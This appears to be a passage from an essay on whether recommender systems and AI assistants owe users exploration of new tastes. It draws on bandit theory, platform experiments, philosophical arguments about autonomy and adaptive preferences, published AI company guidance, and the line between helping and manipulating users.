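Ruth could test her taste for opera in small, reversible steps, but even a small step takes an evening. Suppose her assistant plays her one episode of television a week. A familiar detective series gives her 6 points each time. A new documentary series would give her 9 points a week with probability 0.3 and 4 points otherwise, and she would know which after one episode. Her first documentary is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 points on average, less than the detective series, so a short-sighted assistant will never play it, as with the dramas.

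After that one episode, though, she can stay with whichever series is better, which gives her an average of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.9 points a week.

| Weeks remaining | Detective series throughout | Try the documentary once, then keep the better series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 67.6 |
| 52 | 312 | 357.4 |

On average, the trial loses half a point in the first week and gains 0.9 points in every later week, so it is worthwhile if at least two weeks remain, including the trial week. But seven times in ten, Ruth loses two points and goes back to her detectives. The initial loss would also be larger if she needed longer to judge. If she needed three episodes, the trial would be worthwhile only with at least five weeks remaining, and if her taste grew with practice, as it did with the concerts, an early judgment could be wrong.

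If Ruth plans to cancel her subscription after this week, she can't benefit later from the trial. It may still benefit other viewers, because her reaction is evidence about whether they would like the series.

### Who learns from a trial

A trial can teach the agent about the user, teach the user about herself, and produce data that help the platform serve other people, but often it doesn't do all three.

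Ruth may already know that she loves documentaries from years of watching them at her sister's house. If her assistant plays one, only the assistant learns something about her tastes. Alternatively, she may find a documentary boring but sit through it while she does the ironing. She then knows that she dislikes it, but her viewing log records a completed episode.

The most useful programme for the platform to show Ruth can also differ from the most useful one for her. The platform learns most by showing people new releases that nobody has rated, and Ruth's opinion of a new thriller may be especially useful because she has seen so many thrillers. She would learn more about her own taste from a famous documentary, but if a million people have already rated it, her rating adds almost nothing to the platform's ability to recommend programmes to others.

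### Assisting someone who is still learning

Computer scientists call a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the original motivation was to design medical trials that yield useful knowledge while harming as few patients as possible. In the usual version, whoever chooses also sees the payoff. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, split these roles between a person and a robot. In each round:

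1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has tried so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The robot never sees how much she enjoyed it.

If a person already knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, an assistant can simply give her whatever she has requested most often. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. The same policy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Ruth expects 5.5 points from the documentary and 6 from the detectives, so she asks for the detectives every week. An assistant that treats her requests as settled preferences will play the detectives forever, and neither of them will find out what she is missing. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this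 can get stuck permanently.

An assistant that knew she was learning could play the documentary once without being asked. If she requested it again the following week, the assistant could infer that it was worth 9 points to her, even though it never saw her score. Chan and colleagues show that this approach works quite generally. The robot keeps making the person try every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise supplies their most frequent request. Average regret falls to zero in the long run, as long as the person asks most often for the option that has served them best so far.

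They also trained robots to help simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, with each round turning out either good or bad. The table shows how many good rounds the robots added or removed.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot trained for this kind of learner | Robot trained for someone who knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
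| Stay after a good round, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour uncertain options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who switches after every bad round does poorly alone, since she will abandon an excellent option after one bad evening. She is the easiest to help, because each request reveals whether the previous round was good. With a robot, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. More generally, Chan and colleagues found that people were easier to help when their early requests carried more information about which option was best. (The robot made the near-optimal planner slightly worse only because its training was imperfect. It could have avoided this by doing as she asked.)

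In another version, the robot must either choose for the person or let her choose. If it chooses, it can show her something new, but it doesn't see what she would have chosen. The trained robots first picked options evenly so that she could learn what she liked, then watched her choose, and finally supplied what seemed to be her favourite. The person gets some poor options in the first stage, and the robot needs the second because it can't directly observe how much she liked each option.

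All of this depends on modelling the learner correctly. A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm, and nobody has a reliable model of how Ruth learns. The simulated people also never minded having their requests overridden. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the approach to people who avoid risk, and treats their caution as a bias for the robot to remove. If Ruth simply dislikes risking a bad evening, removing her caution would overrule a preference.

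### Getting people to explore for others

Most platforms can't force anyone to watch anything. Suppose a thousand people with the same tastes visit a platform one after another, and each watches a single episode. Each prefers a guaranteed 6 points to an expected 5.5, so nobody tries the documentary, and together they forgo almost 900 points.

The simplest remedy is to pay someone to explore, and here a payment worth slightly more than half a point would be enough. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2018) cites work by Frazier and colleagues on this approach. Other researchers have asked what a platform can achieve without money, by controlling what it tells people.

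*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models users who choose in turn between two options with fixed but unknown payoffs. Only the platform sees how earlier users fared. The first user takes the option that looks better in advance. If it disappoints, the second user would want to try the other. She can't tell why the platform recommends the other option, so the platform can also send her there when the first result was fairly good, just to learn the payoff. The worse the first result, the sooner the platform sends someone to explore. Once it knows both payoffs, it recommends the better option to everyone.

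Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of users who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are. With a large enough crowd, the average loss per user is almost zero, but those few users are still worse off. They mention the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it lacks data on that route. They add that Waze must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way.

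This method needs some uncertainty about the familiar option. If all thousand viewers know that the detectives are worth exactly 6 points, no message about past viewers can persuade them. It could work if the platform had its own evidence about the documentary, as in a model by Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*. Suppose the platform's research identifies half of all good series before release and never mistakes a bad series for a good one. If research confirms that the documentary is good, the platform recommends it to everyone. If not, the chance that it is good falls from 30% to about 18%, and an episode is worth only about 4.9 points. The platform can still recommend it to some viewers, who don't know whether any evidence supports the advice. Che and Hörner call such unwarranted recommendations "spam". The largest share of viewers who can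 receive it before people stop believing recommendations is

α = (1 − c)ρp / [c(1 − ρp) − p(1 − ρ)]

Here p is the initial chance that the series is good (0.3), and ρ is the chance that research identifies a good one (0.5). The value given up by watching, c, is 0.4, because 6 points is 40% of the way from a bad series at 4 to a good one at 9. The answer is about 47%.

Each viewer who receives spam loses about 1.1 points on average. At the 47% limit, those losses cancel everything the first audience gains from honest recommendations. Its members average 6 points, the same as without the platform, whereas a platform that never sent spam would give them 6.45. All the benefit goes to later viewers, and in this example the total gain exceeds the total loss only if the later audience is more than about twice as large as the first.

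When users keep arriving over time, the best policy in Che and Hörner's model starts with very little spam, since few people could yet know that a new release is good. It sends more as recommendations become more believable, and stops if no good news arrives. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour and Slivkins, 2015) shows how to convert any bandit algorithm into one whose advice self-interested users will follow, while multiplying regret by only a constant. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that shows each user the real results of a preselected set of earlier users. Separate groups of early users then see different histories and try different things.

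A platform may need less deliberate exploration if its users are varied. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) describes how exploration burdens the current user for the benefit of future users, and finds conditions under which sufficiently diverse data make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Documentary fans, for example, would watch the new series by choice and produce the ratings that everyone else needs. But those ratings are mainly evidence about the series, so Ruth may still have to watch a documentary herself to find out whether she likes documentaries.

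Most of this theory also assumes that each person visits only once, so those who explore never benefit from it. But Ruth returns every week, and a platform that spread the trials among regular users like her could give many of them better recommendations later in return. It could also tell them it was doing this.

### When a trial changes the user

In the models so far, a trial can reveal a taste but can't alter it. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, drop this assumption. In each round, a recommender shows a menu of k items out of n, and the user picks one with probability

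score of the item / total score of all the items on the menu

Each of Ruth's scores depends on the mix of items she has chosen before. Suppose her score for a genre is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of her past choices. If 90% of those choices were thrillers and the rest were dramas, thrillers score 0.91 and dramas 0.19, so she picks a thriller over a drama 83% of the time. If she had chosen the two equally often, she would be equally likely to pick either.

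The recommender starts without a model of how a user's scores respond to her history. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm therefore begins with menus that keep her choices close to an even mix of all items, and varies the mix slightly to measure how her scores change. It then uses what it has learned to increase the recommender's reward, such as advertising revenue, while keeping her choices varied.

They prove that no algorithm can be sure of nearly matching the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how her tastes respond. A strategy that brings rewards late may require an early commitment that the recommender can't reverse, made before it knows which rewards are coming. They therefore use a weaker standard, comparing the recommender only with mixes of items that it could get her to choose whatever she had chosen before. By this standard, regret over T rounds grows roughly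 as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

If the user always gives every item some minimum score, this standard covers nearly all highly varied mixes. Agarwal and Brown take this as an argument for variety, since a user deep in a "rabbit hole" of similar content may be hard to bring back. Variety keeps the recommender's options open, and it may keep Ruth's open too. But these theorems measure only the recommender's regret, not whether Ruth is better off.

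*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) considers users whose preferences depend more on their recent choices than on older ones. If such a user's liking for an item also grows roughly in proportion to how often she has chosen it, the recommender can do nearly as well as if it could pick almost any mix of items for her to consume. This makes it easier for her to leave a rabbit hole, but also easier for the recommender to lead her wherever revenue is highest.

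### Exploration on real platforms

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes three live experiments in which Google researchers added exploration to a recommendation platform with billions of users. In the first, they rewarded the recommender for spreading its recommendations more evenly across items. Recommendations became more varied, but the platform's main measure of user enjoyment did not improve significantly.

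The second experiment ran for six weeks and was more selective. The recommender got four times the usual reward when a user enjoyed something from a topic she hadn't engaged with in the past week. The enjoyment measure rose significantly, and people returned on more days. They also engaged with more topics than the control group did, and the gap widened from week to week. In the third experiment, which lasted two weeks, the researchers also marked in each user's history which items had earned the extra reward, and found further gains. More of the users who had been active on only one to four days in a fortnight became regulars.

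These results suggest that variety alone does little for users, while unfamiliar items they turn out to like can do more. Before going live, Chen and colleagues had found that the selective reward lowered a standard measure of accuracy from 0.070 to 0.063 and raised the rate of relevant surprises from 0.037 to 0.044. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this reward. The widening gap in topics is harder to interpret, because users may have been developing new interests or the recommender may have been getting better at finding interests they already had.

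Ordinary trials can miss much of the value of exploration. If data from one group's exploration improve the recommender for everybody, the control group benefits too, so comparing the groups leaves out that shared benefit. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in a four-week experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service. They trained two versions of the recommender, one with data from exploration and one without, and showed exploratory videos to some users of each. These videos came from creators new to those users and made up about 6% of what they saw. The table compares each group with users who had neither the videos nor the data.

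| What users received | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| A recommender trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

A "strong connection" means that a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. The first two rows show that users who saw exploratory videos without the improved recommender engaged less, while others benefited from a better recommender without having to explore. Users who had both showed roughly no net change in engagement and formed more connections. A platform could therefore have a minority of users do the exploring and give the benefit to everyone else, or spread both across all users.

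The harm from exploration also depends on where the unfamiliar items appear. In *Where to Explore*, Chen and Hegde (2025) tested random titles on a streaming platform with over 100 million monthly users. When they scattered the titles through the main row of personal recommendations, engagement fell by 0.13%. When they put them in a separate row called "Something Completely Different", far enough down the page that only about a tenth of sessions reached it, engagement rose by 0.28%. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.43 and p = 0.06), so the safest conclusion is that the separate row did no detectable harm. Using data from that row to improve everyone's recommendations then raised engagement by 0.94%, a clearly significant gain. But people who never scroll that far get the better recommendations without seeing the random titles, and Ruth, who usually finds a thriller in the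 first row, would be one of them.

Platforms can also encourage exploration without choosing at random. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a test on 10% of users of the shopping app Dewu, in which a language model suggested interests they might have beyond their usual ones. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, and the click-through rate rose by 0.07%. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week trial with tens of millions of members of a video service. Adding explanations to recommendations increased viewing of titles people hadn't watched before by 0.2%, and sessions in which they found something to play by 0.3%. An explanation may give viewers a reason to try something new while leaving the choice to them.

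*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a point beyond which more novelty stops helping and may start to reduce relevance or engagement. The same amount of exploration could therefore be too little for one user and too much for another.

Nearly all the outcomes in these trials are things that platforms want, such as clicks, viewing and return visits, so they are weak evidence about what users learned. *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (2025), which reports a seven-day test on another platform with billions of users, measures a "novel interest discovery rate". It describes this both as the number of new interests that users discover and as a sign of how quickly the system discovers them, although either could happen without the other. A trial could separate the two by hiding the recommendations for an evening and asking people to choose for themselves, much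 as Rafieian and Zuo did with simulated users. If Ruth had learned something about her own taste from exploration, she should choose better than someone whose recommender had done all the learning.

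## Whether agents owe their users exploration

If Ruth spent an evening without recommendations and chose badly, that would suggest she had learned little about her own tastes. It would not show that anyone had wronged her. A restaurant may do its regulars good by suggesting new dishes, but it breaks no duty by bringing them the usual. The claim that agents owe their users exploration is stronger. It means that a developer who leaves exploration out fails those users in some way. (Software can't owe anything itself, so the duty falls on whoever builds and runs it.)

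### What Ruth loses without noticing

One argument for such a duty appeals to Ruth's welfare:

1. Ruth would be better off if she found out that she likes dramas.
2. If the agent carries on as it is, she probably won't find out.
3. The agent could make this much more likely at little cost to her.
4. An agent that can do its user a lot of good at little cost to her ought to do it.

Someone might reject the first premise because Ruth is content. She may have built up 100 points of regret in the technical sense without feeling any regret. But people can lose out without noticing. If an adviser leaves a client's savings in an account that pays 1% when an equally safe one pays 3%, the client has grounds for complaint even if she never checks the rates.

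This comparison works if Ruth already has a taste for dramas, because she is then missing something by her present standards. It works less well if she would have to develop the taste, because she doesn't yet want dramas, whereas savers already want more money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. An agent can aim at what a person would want if she were better informed, as long as her preferences change only because she learns. If her values themselves change, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so this aim gives the agent no guidance.

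The second premise needs less evidence than it might seem to, because the welfare argument depends on whether the agent could help Ruth, not on whether it caused the problem. The argument would still apply even if Ruth might never have discovered dramas on her own, just as Delaney and colleagues' subjects left good options untried with no agent involved. The third premise is plausible for films, where a failed trial wastes an evening, but much less plausible for jobs or houses.

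The fourth premise is the weakest. A greengrocer who is sure that a customer would love quinces has no duty to get her to try one. An assistant may have such a duty because it acts on Ruth's behalf, as the financial adviser does for his client, while a greengrocer sells to his customers. But that reason depends on a view about the agent's role, so the welfare argument can't establish a duty on its own.

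### What the agent replaced

Before she had an assistant, Ruth found films by flicking through channels, browsing shelves and asking friends. She sat through some bad ones and learned what she disliked. The displacement argument starts from there:

1. Searching for films taught Ruth about her own tastes.
2. The agent took over the search, so she stopped learning from it.
3. Anyone who takes away something useful to a person, in a way she is unlikely to notice, owes her a replacement or at least a warning.

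Ruth may have learned little from searching, since she may have gone straight to the thriller shelf every time. This is an obvious objection to the first premise, but it affects only how much the agent owes her. Suppose she used to try an unfamiliar genre one evening in ten and now does so one evening in 50. Over 100 evenings, she has eight fewer trials because of the agent. If she never tried anything unfamiliar, she has lost none and the agent owes her nothing on this argument, though the welfare argument might still apply. The agent can also make up for lost trials more efficiently than searching provided them, since it doesn't need to bring back the bad films.

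One objection to the third premise is that Ruth got what she asked for. People who buy a washing machine don't expect the manufacturer to keep up their skill at washing by hand. But they know what they are giving up. Ruth has little reason to suspect that she was learning anything by browsing, and good recommendations hide the loss until she has to choose alone. The agent also depends on its user's skill in a way that a washing machine doesn't. It learns from Ruth's choices and corrections, so if she gets worse at judging what she likes, its evidence about her may get worse too.

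If Ruth hears all this and still doesn't want to search, the objection succeeds, because she has knowingly accepted the loss. The displacement argument therefore supports a warning more than a replacement.

### Mill and the practice of choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting people live in their own ways. The first is that nobody knows in advance which ways of life will suit which people, so a society needs "experiments of living" that others can learn from. The second is that people develop their judgement by making choices, as they develop their muscles by using them, whereas someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation.

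Mill's view of judgement suggests an argument that an agent's developer should make sure Ruth remains able to choose unaided. Being able to decide for herself what to want is good for her, apart from how well her choices turn out. This ability weakens without practice, and she gets less practice when the agent chooses for her.

But Ruth may have used her own judgement to decide that choosing films isn't worth the effort. A surgeon who saves her concentration for the operating theatre is no less autonomous because an assistant picks what she watches afterwards. A defender of Mill can accept this for films and still worry about careers, friendships and politics, which people discuss with the same assistants. Ruth also has to remain able to make a decision herself if she is to take it back from her assistant.

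The claim that judgement weakens without use is also empirical, and Mill offered no measurements. For tastes, the most direct evidence comes from Rafieian and Zuo's simulation, in which users who had depended on a recommender chose worse without it. Real people may keep more of their judgement because they still choose for themselves in other parts of their lives.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support every kind of exploration. If the assistant puts on a drama without asking, Ruth may learn whether she likes it, but she doesn't practise choosing. She would get more practice from an evening without recommendations, or from picking one of three unfamiliar films with good descriptions. Someone who cares mainly about her autonomy could therefore oppose a trial that the welfare argument supports.

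Mill's experiments of living are a separate matter. If Ruth spent a year on opera and hated it, her friends might still learn from her experience. But Mill wanted society to permit such experiments, and he did not propose enlisting people in them. An agent that used Ruth's evenings to inform everyone else would burden her for the public's benefit. Even if that were justified, the agent wouldn't owe it to Ruth.

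### What a good assistant would do

Tan, Carroll and colleagues ask what an agent should aim at if it helps the same person for years. They argue against aiming to satisfy her preferences. These change through drift, deliberate effort and adaptation to circumstances as well as through learning, so it is unclear which preferences should count.

Tan and colleagues conclude that an agent should meet the standards of its role, so a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They suggest that a good assistant isn't certain about what a person wants and doesn't carry her preferences from one context to another without good reason. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them grow and change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without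 manipulating or restricting them. It also takes other people's values into account.

This departs less from current practice than it sounds. When people rate a language model's answers during training, they usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Tan and colleagues argue that developers already use these ratings as evidence about a standard, even though they describe the method as learning human preferences.

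One objection is that many agents have a narrower job. Tan and colleagues accept that serving learned preferences can be fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The same reasoning could apply to a film recommender. But an agent with a narrow task can still have a broad effect, as when an app chooses nearly all the music someone hears.

What counts as a good assistant is also unclear. An excellent butler may serve the same breakfast for 30 years without comment, but a tutor who kept a pupil on the same book that long would be terrible. Tan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards, and want the people affected to agree on one. Until they do, the role argument gives Ruth only a provisional claim. OpenAI now calls its model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but the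 new name doesn't settle whether the job is more like a butler's or a tutor's.

Finally, an assistant could let Ruth's values change by not interfering, or it could give them opportunities to change. Tan and colleagues write that a good assistant "enables" growth and change, which could mean either. They also say it doesn't try to optimise a person's life, which counts against reading "enables" as very active intervention. Offering Ruth a drama now and then would be consistent with both remarks.

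### Wanting little because little was on offer

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, a term he used more narrowly than von Weizsäcker. People form these preferences when they stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. Elster contrasted this with deliberately trimming one's desires, which he thought was compatible with autonomy. He argued that if people are satisfied only because they have given up wanting more, their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a society serves them. It is an equally poor measure of how well an agent serves them if the agent limited their options.

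Ruth's taste for thrillers would be adaptive in Elster's sense if she had once wanted slow films, her assistant had kept failing to find any, and she had gradually decided that slow films were pretentious. But if she has never come across a drama, she just lacks information.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a much more serious case, that of women in a poor, arid part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem not to have regarded their condition as unjust before a government programme raised the subject. Nussbaum concluded that governments can't rely on people's wants alone, and proposed a list of things that everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be. People may still decline these opportunities, so someone with enough to eat is free to fast. Her argument supports having agents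 offer people more options without making them use any.

Serene Khader sets a stricter test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in bad conditions, and they would probably give it up in better ones. Khader also warns outsiders against assuming that deprived people can't think for themselves, since many are making a sensible choice among bad options. She wants the people concerned to help decide whether anything should change.

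Ruth's preference for thrillers easily passes this test, because people can flourish without family dramas. But suppose a job site has shown a cleaner only cleaning jobs for five years, and she has stopped considering anything else. Or suppose a lonely man says he no longer wants friends because a companion app is easier to talk to. These preferences may be keeping them from important parts of a good life, and the agents may have helped produce them, so the case for showing them alternatives is much stronger than it is for Ruth. Khader's warning still applies, though. The cleaner may have chosen her work because the hours let her look after her children, so the site should ask her before assuming she has given up.

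### The case for leaving people alone

Mill is an awkward ally for anyone who wants agents to improve their users, because he also held that a person's own good is never enough to justify compelling him. If Ruth asks for a thriller and the agent plays a drama for her own good, it has overruled her on a matter that concerns only her. This is disrespectful, though hardly compulsion, since she can turn the film off. Mill did think that others may offer someone advice and encouragement, or even press it on him, as long as he makes the final decision. By that standard, an agent may suggest a drama. But an assistant that talks to Ruth every day could suggest dramas hundreds of times, and at some point its advice would become pressure.

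People can also have good reasons to keep their tastes. Ruth may watch thrillers because she used to watch them with her father, or because after work she wants to know roughly what to expect. Someone who rereads the same novelist every winter may have tried dozens of others before any agent was keeping records. Those records wouldn't distinguish her from a reader who has never tried anyone else. An agent with a general duty to promote exploration would treat both readers' habits as a problem to fix, but people who are content with their tastes shouldn't have to defend them.

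An agent could respect this by letting users say once that they are happy as they are. That answer may go out of date like any other preference, so the agent could reasonably ask again after a year or two, though asking every week would defeat the purpose.

Exploration takes time as well. If a person uses a dozen services for films, music, food, news and so on, and each makes one unfamiliar suggestion a week, she would get 624 a year, and most would probably be no use to her. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public guidance on how its models should behave, warns that trivial questions may waste users' time and attention; trivial suggestions may do the same.

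The hardest objection is that there is no neutral direction for exploration. Ruth has never tried opera, hunting, poker or a religious retreat, and any shortlist of these reflects somebody's idea of a good life. Choosing at random from a catalogue doesn't avoid the problem, because its owner decided what to include. People also disagree about whether exploration is good, and a strict religious family might call the same offer temptation. Lawfare makes a related criticism of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, arguing that its emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing reflects the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

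One reply is that an endless supply of thrillers isn't neutral either. OpenAI argued similarly about politics in its 2025 guidance, writing that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative." But if both courses favour something, the agent still needs a way to choose between them. The best available answer is to let Ruth pick the direction. She can only pick from what she has heard of, so the agent would have to show her a broad range of possibilities. Somebody would still have to decide what to include, so this would reduce the developer's influence without removing it.

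### From staying out of the way to starting unasked

These objections are strong against some forms of help and very weak against others, so it is useful to separate four duties that an agent might have.

| Possible duty | What it would mean for Ruth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to block change | When she looks for dramas, the agent finds good ones and updates its profile of her | Some changes would harm her |
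| To disclose narrowing | The agent tells her that 47 of its last 50 suggestions were thrillers | Someone has to decide what counts as narrow |
| To offer exploration | She can open a list of unfamiliar films, or switch such offers off | It takes time, and someone has to choose what to offer |
| To start exploration unasked | A drama begins when she was expecting a thriller | It overrides her choice |

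The duty not to block change is the easiest to defend. It matters only once Ruth's tastes start to change, so it takes none of her time and leaves settled tastes alone. It doesn't apply when she has asked in advance for help resisting a change, as she might with the betting app.

Disclosure takes a few seconds and follows fairly directly from the displacement argument. To be useful, it has to cover what the agent offered as well as what Ruth chose. A message that mentioned only her love of thrillers would hide the agent's part in it. The news readers in Liu and colleagues' study became more aware of their filter bubbles but did not consistently read more widely. That result is disappointing in terms of welfare, but the developer has met its duty if that duty is to let people decide for themselves whether to go on as they are.

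How much exploration an agent should offer depends on how many of a person's choices it controls and how much those choices matter. If Ruth opens a film app once a month, she learns about films mostly from other sources, so the app has little narrowing to make up for. A general assistant that selects her news, her music and the jobs she hears about has a much greater responsibility, and the role argument applies to it more clearly.

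Only the welfare argument supports starting exploration unasked, and the autonomy argument counts against it. An agent should therefore get permission first. Ruth might agree to a surprise every other Friday, for example, and could cancel whenever she liked. Platforms already add unfamiliar items to people's feeds without asking. One new item in a list of 20 is closer to an offer than to a film that starts by itself, because Ruth can scroll past it. But if the platform put the item there mainly to collect data for other users, she is entitled to know.

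### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two companies that develop conversational assistants have said publicly how they want their models to treat users' long-term interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and should respect her right to make decisions about her own life. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, not in the way that media designed to hold people's attention are.

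Their test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that her dependence isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

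By this test, Ruth can probably let Claude pick her films. If she has said she wants broader tastes, Claude should help her develop them, so the test supports a duty to offer exploration to people who want it. It also somewhat supports disclosure, since Ruth can't properly reflect on her reliance unless she knows what she loses by it. The test has the same weakness as Gintis's standard, since the assistant may have shaped what Ruth would endorse. Askell and colleagues go a little further when they list supporting a person's growth among the signs of real care, though in the same sentence they describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

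OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the new version is organised around five values. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Mill's concern. An assistant that gradually left Ruth unable to choose without it would fall short of this value, however good its choices were. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone prefers.

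Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 Model Spec is still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI thinks about these cases. It says the assistant should help users find their own way in the wider world and not make decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. The approved answer helps her think about when her feelings began to change, and the rejected one tells her to leave him.

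The 2025 text also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. This rule might not cover the kind of lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe. An assistant that praises thrillers because it has noted that Ruth likes them has no obvious agenda of its own, and may only be trying to please her. Another passage comes closer to supporting exploration. It tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, but never to let this assumption override instructions. That would justify occasionally offering Ruth a drama, but not playing one when she had asked for a thriller.

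OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. The same document commits OpenAI to pursuing user benefit, not revenue or time in its products that doesn't benefit the user. This commitment matters for exploration because a company could otherwise present any suggestion that increased use as an opportunity for personal growth.

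None of these passages requires a model to tell users that its suggestions have become narrow, or to start exploring without being asked. Leaving out unasked exploration is easy to defend, but telling users about the narrowing would fit both companies' stated aims and take little effort.

Published guidance also only partly determines how a product behaves. OpenAI tested its models against the entire earlier Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These overall figures don't show how well either model supports people's ability to choose. OpenAI also notes that the guidance describes the model, not the entire product, which includes features such as memory. The guidance can cover how a model uses a note that Ruth likes thrillers, but the people who design the memory may decide whether that note ever expires.

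Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does. A streaming company could reasonably limit a Claude-based film assistant to its own catalogue, and the assistant would then suggest slow family dramas to Ruth only if the catalogue included some.

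## Telling help from manipulation

A streaming company that limits its assistant to its own catalogue has a stake in what Ruth comes to like. Its assistant could help her find new tastes or steer her towards whatever the company can supply most cheaply, and she might not notice the difference. Suppose it does one of the following:

- It tells Ruth that she has watched little except thrillers, suggests a slow family drama, and warns her that some thriller fans find it too quiet.
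- It offers a row called "Discover something new", in which a studio has paid for the top place.
- It shows her only dull dramas, so that she decides dramas aren't for her and goes back to thrillers. The company has hundreds of thrillers and few good dramas, and doesn't want her to develop a taste it can't satisfy.
- Over a year, it leads her in small steps from films to quiz shows, which cost little and which she almost always watches to the end.

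Most people would call the honest suggestion help and the dull dramas manipulation. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what separates the two, so they also disagree about whether the paid slot and the quiz shows are help or manipulation.

### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions in a way that person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Someone who is persuaded is given reasons to weigh, and someone who is coerced is left with only one acceptable option, but both know what is happening. Manipulation may cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm.

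The recommender's influence can be open even if Ruth doesn't understand its code. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there and how it is meant to affect them. Influence is hidden when a reasonable guess would be wrong. If the paid slot has no label, Ruth will assume that the drama is there because she might like it. She will also assume that the company is trying to find her good dramas, so the dull ones are hidden influence too. So is the slow move to quiz shows, if somebody planned it.

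A label would tell users that the slot is paid for, but it might not make the slot less effective. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often people chose the books that a chatbot promoted.

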